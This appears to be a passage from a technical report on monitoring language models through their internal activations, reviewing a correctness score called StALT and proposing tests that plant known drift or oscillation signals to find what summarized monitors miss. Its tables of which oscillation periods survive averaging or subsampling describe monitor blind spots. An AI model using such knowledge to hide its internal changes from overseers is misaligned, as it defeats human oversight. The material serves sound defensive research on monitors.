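In May 2026, Furuya and Tanimura tested whether averaging over layers hides the signs of successful reasoning. They start from the full grid of movements between tokens and between layers. At each token, their score gives the most weight to the layers that change the state most:

$$m_t = \sum_{l} w_{t,l}\,\lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert$$

The weights $w_{t,l}$ come from applying softmax to the movements between layers, so they add up to 1 at each token. The final score, StALT, is a single number, the average of $m_t$ over the answer. Unlike a plain average, it keeps each layer paired with its step until the end.

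Furuya and Tanimura compared this score with coarser summaries on five sets of questions, using each to predict whether an answer was correct. These are the average AUCs, calculated from their results:

| Score | Three Qwen3 models | SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Movement between tokens, averaged over all layers | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Movement between layers, averaged over all tokens | 0.58 | 0.56 |
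| Length of the answer (shorter counts as better) | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Averaging over all layers loses 4 to 6 points of AUC, so the choice of layer matters. But counting tokens, which requires no access to activations, does almost as well as StALT on the Qwen3 models and much better on the other two. StALT captures some information besides length, since it still worked among answers of similar length in the only model tested this way.

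In practice, the score also seems to depend on little more than one layer per token. When the softmax temperature is near zero, only the layer with the largest change counts. On one mathematics benchmark, raising the temperature from near zero to the standard value of 1 left the AUC unchanged to four decimal places in four of the five reasoning models.

The direction of movement carried information about correctness, even though versions based on cosine similarity scored far below chance. Furuya and Tanimura conclude from those low scores that the signal lies mainly in how far the state moves and not in its direction, but this doesn't follow. Reversing the score for Qwen3-8B on school mathematics raises its AUC from 0.16 to 0.84, which beats StALT's 0.81. Cosine similarity falls when the state changes direction, so the low AUC means that correct answers involved more change of direction,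 while the score treated such change as a sign of error.

Averaging the score over time probably hid something as well. On graduate-level science questions, turning on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode made it more accurate and nearly tripled the length of its answers, but its average score fell. The researchers suggest that the many tokens used to recall facts diluted those used for reasoning. The average alone can't test this explanation, but plotting the score token by token would help.

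### Why not keep everything

Discarding information can improve a monitor, because much of that information is noise. Averaging 100 independent readings makes the noise ten times smaller. For example, Luo and colleagues spliced together a text from four subjects. In the activations of the slow features, the cosine similarity between tokens from the same subject was only 0.03 higher than between tokens from different subjects. Smoothing over time increased this gap to 0.57. Part of the increase is automatic, since neighboring tokens share most of a smoothed state and usually have the same subject. But tokens far apart within a subject also had similar states.

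Limited training data is another reason to summarize. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8.2 million numbers for a reply of 1,000 tokens. A probe that learned a separate weight for each number from a few hundred conversations would mostly fit chance patterns in those conversations. The Iris Cyber Probe's memory likewise helped only with enough training data. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies to an ideal analysis, not to a probe that has to learn from examples.

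A full history would also let a monitor test many more patterns, each of which could raise a false alarm. A few well-chosen summaries are therefore better for routine use, provided the operator saves the text for replay and knows which changes the summaries can miss.

### Planting a known change

The operator can test what a summary leaves out by adding a change of known size to normal trajectories and measuring how often the monitor still detects it. The Gemini researchers similarly inserted harmful requests into code, and Luo and colleagues joined texts on different subjects at known points.

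The simplest version works on recorded activations. The operator replays normal conversations, keeps the full history and adds a signal along a chosen direction $v$:

$$h'_t = h_t + a_t\,v$$

For drift, $a_t$ rises slowly and stays high. For oscillation, it swings between positive and negative values with a chosen period. The test should include the direction the monitor reads and others, such as differences between states from unrelated conversations, because testing only the monitored direction can't show what a projection leaves out.

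The effect of a summary on a regular swing is easy to calculate. This table shows how much of the swing remains after three common ways of reducing the history:

| Period in tokens | Sliding mean over 10 tokens | Moving average with λ = 0.9 | Every tenth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | Looks constant |
| 4 | 14% | 7% | Full size, but the period looks like 20 |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | Looks constant |
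| 40 | 90% | 56% | Full size |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 96% | Full size |

Real activations contain noise, so the operator also has to measure detection rates. A detector that reads the full history and another that reads only the summary should have the same false-positive rate on unchanged conversations. Limiting that rate to 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 unchanged conversations. The operator then runs both detectors on conversations with planted changes of various sizes and periods. If the full-history detector finds 95 of 100 planted drifts and the summary detector finds 93, the summary is good enough for drifts of that size. If the summary detector finds only 4 of 100 planted oscillations and the full-history detector finds 90, the monitor needs a second statistic, such as a comparison of states several steps apart. If neither detector finds the change, the test gives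 no information about the summary, because the change may have been too small or the analysis too weak.

Adding numbers to a recording doesn't show how a model behaves when its state changes, because the rest of the computation never reacts. A second round of tests should cause the changes while the model is running. The software could tell the model to adopt another character at a known turn to test for drift, or switch the instruction back and forth to test for oscillation. The tests should also include broken text, because confidence can rise during a breakdown, as it did in the looped models with strong noise. Timing is less exact in these tests because the model may react late or not at all, so people who can't see the monitor's readings should mark where the behavior changed.
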